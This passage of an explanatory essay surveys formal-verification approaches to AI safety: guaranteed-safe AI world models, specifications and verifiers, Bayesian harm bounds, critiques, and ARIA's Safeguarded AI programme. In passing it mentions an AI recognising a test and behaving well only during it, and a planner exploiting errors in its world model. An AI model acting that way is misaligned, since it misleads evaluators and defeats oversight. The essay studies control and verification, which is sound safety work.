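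Their definition adds two conditions. The specification should express the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on similar roads with similar traffic. The traffic may change as other drivers get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering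 theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

They grade possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
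| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | An automated search for failures using inputs and outputs |
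| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in any context | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
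| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can rely on a small checker without reading the proof.

The highest level for world models suits properties that don't depend on the world. "The program never returns more than 100 characters" is true or false regardless of what happens outside the computer. At level 4, engineers would prove that a simplified model allows for everything the laws of physics permit. They might build it in stages, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

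Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5 and cite work by Ivanov and colleagues on self-driving cars as an example. That rating seems too high for the model of the racing car described earlier. Its equations ignored sideways slip and the deflection of laser rays, and nobody had derived them formally from physical laws.

Specifications become harder to write as an AI's task becomes more open-ended. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to determine what the chatbot believes from its network.

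A measurable substitute for the intended goal, such as the number of complaints, may work until the system starts to optimize for it. A chatbot could then reduce complaints by making it difficult to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. For example, a system can completely satisfy "fill the tank to at least 90 litres", but not "pump as much water as possible".

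One proposal is to specify the behaviour of a whole machine when its parts are hard to specify. No one can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but "the car must not hit a pedestrian" is much easier to formalize. Another is to use a specification that is stricter than necessary. A developer could require that an AI has no incentive to influence anything outside its computer, though this would also rule out many useful systems.

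### A self-driving car with a backup

One of the paper's examples is an automated driving system. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by importance. A designer might rank avoiding pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above a smooth ride. The world model is a set of driving scenarios that describe the road, the weather, the car's components and the behaviour of other road users. Experts write some of these descriptions, and programs learn others from data.

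The car uses neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. A run-time monitor checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they are about to fail, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core safety rules and a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

Mobileye's safe-distance formula shows how this could work. In the earlier example, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the safe gap grew from 56.5 to 76.7 metres when the rear car's braking fell from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. If a wet stretch ahead will reduce the rear car's braking by the same amount and the gap stays at 56.5 metres, the car has to slow to about 17.4 metres per second before it reaches the water. A monitor that detects the water only when the tyres slip would be too late, so the design requires one that predicts the loss of braking and acts before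 it happens.

The other examples range from nearly feasible tasks to very ambitious ones. A system that translates programs from C to Rust has to preserve what each program does and avoid listed types of security flaw. Its world model has to describe only the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. An agent that diagnoses diseases would need a model of human physiology, pathology and environmental causes of illness.

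### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, another author of the paper, has proposed a way to limit the probability of harm when nobody knows which world model is right. A network trained on data tends to settle on one explanation and can be confidently wrong in a new situation. Bengio's approach keeps many theories and weighs them by how well they explain the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T after seeing data D is

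P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here P(T) is the probability of the theory before the data, and P(D | T) is the probability that the theory gave to those data. The risk of an action a is then an average over all the theories:

P(harm | a, D) = sum over T of P(harm | a, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose three theories remain, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. An action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under the first, 5 per cent under the second and 80 per cent under the third. The weighted average risk is 0.09 + 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.34 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the least likely theory. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 per cent, the system must reject the action, although the risk under the most likely theory is only a tenth of that limit.

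Real problems have too many possible theories for an exact calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two kinds of approximation. Generative flow networks are neural networks trained to produce theories in proportion to their probability. Sequential Monte Carlo methods keep a collection of candidate theories and update it as data arrive. Both approach the right answer with more computing time. The developer can make the theories easier to inspect by favouring those that translate into ordinary language and back with little error.

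After any finite amount of computing, however, the estimate may be too low. In the example above, a program that draws 100 theories at random has a 37 per cent chance of never drawing the third one. It would then estimate a risk of about half a per cent and allow the action. The calculation also assumes that the true theory, or one close enough to it, is among the candidates, and that each theory contains a usable definition of harm.

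### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares these proposals with the calculations that structural engineers use to model forces and estimate tolerances in buildings and bridges. Supporters of the proposals hope to go much further by adding a formal specification and obtaining very strong guarantees about the real world. Dickson and another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, object that the physical world is hard to model exactly, that nobody can measure its initial conditions well enough, and that the approach moves the difficulty of safety into the world model.

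Supporters reply that a model does not have to be exact. No readable model could predict people's behaviour accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Mobileye's driving rules already do this by allowing for any braking by the car in front up to a fixed limit. But a larger set leaves the AI less freedom. If a car had to allow for everything a pedestrian could physically do, it might have to crawl past every pavement.

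The guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose that chance is at most ε at each step, whatever happened before. A policy proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a household robot that takes one step a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this gives a guaranteed probability of safety of about 92 per cent over a day and 7 per cent over 30 days. The robot may be much safer than that, because most errors in a model cause no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. The formula also needs a value for ε that remains valid for the chosen policy. An AI that searches for plans that look good in the model may favour situations in which the model is wrong.

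Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate world models to exist. This is a reasonable point about what is possible in principle. But an AI needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's model might also be a network that no person can read.

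The objection about initial conditions is strongest for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. If errors double every day, an error of one millionth of a unit grows to a whole unit in 20 days. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days.

Omohundro replies that simulating a system from its starting point is only one way to prove something about it, and gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The weight's energy is

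E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from its resting point. Without outside forces, this energy never increases. Suppose the mass is 1 kilogram and the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and the weight starts somewhere within 10 centimetres of its resting point at no more than 1 metre per second. Its energy is then at most 1 joule, so it can never move more than √(2/100) metres, or about 14 centimetres, from that point. Nobody needs to know exactly where it started or calculate its path.

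This answers the objection for machines that have such a conserved or shrinking quantity, and engineers can often design machines that do. It doesn't help much with questions that depend on detailed facts about living things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not establish whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that depends on how human cells are made. Scientists have to learn this from observation, which leaves some uncertainty.

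Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that their approach moves the difficulty into the world model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. The racing-car trials show why this is useful. Because the proof contained a formula for the laser readings, Ivanov and colleagues could trace the crashes to rays that did not fit it. But they learned this only after the crashes, which would be a poor way to discover an error in a model of an AI capable of catastrophe.

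### Designing for proof in narrow domains

Another reply, which Omohundro makes in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that people need to design systems whose safety can be formally verified. Engineers can choose such systems despite the halting problem, which critics of software verification often cite. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but an engineer doesn't need a method that works for every program and can reject any program that comes without a proof.

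Both papers therefore recommend starting with narrow tasks. Examples include building a computer that no one can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. None of these requires a general definition of harm. Omohundro argues that provable hardware protections would allow hard limits on how much computing power an AI can use and on its ability to copy itself.

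But a narrow specification may cover less than people want. A list of forbidden DNA sequences is easy to formalize, but "any sequence that could produce a dangerous virus" is not. An attacker could look for a harmful sequence that isn't on the list, much as attackers of image classifiers alter images in ways that no certificate covers.

Physical attacks are a problem even when the specification is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. They want to extend the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors whose physical behaviour engineers can prove. These parts would reveal any failure or tampering, and some would erase their secret keys if someone tried to open them. These proofs would require the kind of model at level 4 in the table. They expect that producing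 and checking such models will take immense computation.

### AI that writes proofs and specifications

The proposals depend on AI to make this much proving practical. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a program that had proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of MetaMath theorems, and they expected that AI would soon prove properties of software far faster than people could. That prediction has held up for some software. In 2026, Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs for 123 software libraries (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

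Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialist AI that dealt only with mathematics and computer science and acted only through a theorem prover. It would know little about the outside world and so have few ways to do damage. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the library project lacks that safeguard, and a proof checker can't stop an AI with other tools from misusing them.

Specifications have improved less. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of specifications, with help from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticize them and find cases in which two versions disagree. For the factoring program in the first section, AI could find that 1 × 14 satisfies "A × B = 14" but not a version that excludes 1. A person could then choose between the versions by looking at that example instead of comparing formulas.

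This method needs a person to recognise the better answer, and it can miss errors that both versions share. Tolmach and Klaus collected evidence suggesting that language models often misdescribe even existing programs, which are much easier to specify than harm to people.

Omohundro also argues that past reluctance to use formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because more powerful adversaries will make proofs more necessary and better AI will make them easier to produce. But Omohundro expects the change to be very difficult and agrees that it "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Existing computers, power stations and laboratories would remain vulnerable until people replaced them.

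### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest test of these ideas so far. ARIA published the first plan for it in early 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second plan for ARIA's programme, summarizes the original aims. ARIA wanted to show that the most capable AI systems could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework for verifying that its use is safe. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, a second would develop machine learning to use them, and a third would apply the results. ARIA set aside £18 million for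 the machine-learning part.

ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, while it was choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, a trend that the evaluation organization METR confirmed with its measurements. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop abilities that Dalrymple now expected general models to acquire soon anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

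ARIA said it still believed in the programme's vision of guaranteed safety. It moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which it now wanted to make useful for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical machines.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control are exposed to attack because they now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires. Dalrymple chose this area partly because AI might change society sooner than expected and results in information technology come quickly. Developers of leading AI models could also use the verification tools for training. A model can sometimes pass software tests without solving the problem, but a proof is much harder to fake because it has to cover every case.

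Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, was its director by the time the second plan appeared in May 2026. The plan repeats the explanation about rapid progress and adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Neither reason implies that the mathematics had failed.

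The new plan has two parts, tools and applications. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can describe software, physical machines and neural networks in one model. A typical specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The tools would also include a database for many AI agents working in parallel. The database could require a valid proof before accepting a new fact.

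When an exact proof is infeasible, the plan's preferred alternative is a neural certificate, a trained function that plays the same role as the energy of the weight on a spring. An AI does the difficult task of finding the certificate, and a small trusted program checks that the certificate has the required properties.

Much of the plan concerns the work people would still have to do. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to understand and audit. ARIA is therefore funding research on software that points out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and on fair ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks. It also wants proofs that one organization can check without seeing another's secrets.

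The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites the seL4 kernel, which withstood attacks on a real helicopter, as evidence that the approach can work. He expects AI to reduce the labour of proving larger systems. Later projects might cover medical devices, energy grids and scientific models. Where even the causes are uncertain, the plan suggests checking that a scientific model is consistent instead of trying to prove it correct.

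One project funded in 2026 is Keystone, a collaboration that includes Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. An error in that software could take the service down or expose one customer's data to another customer sharing the processor. ARIA wrote in its call for these projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker tests every proof. Keystone's proofs would not cover what the model writes.

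*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, sees a similar role for proof. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that proof can eliminate entire classes of flaws and secure large parts of vulnerable systems, but cannot remove every risk.

Ammann lists several open questions for ARIA. The plan assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but how much they help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. ARIA is watching whether leading models are likely to remain steerable until 2030. It is also considering another call for applications in 2027, depending on how quickly the methods spread beyond cybersecurity.
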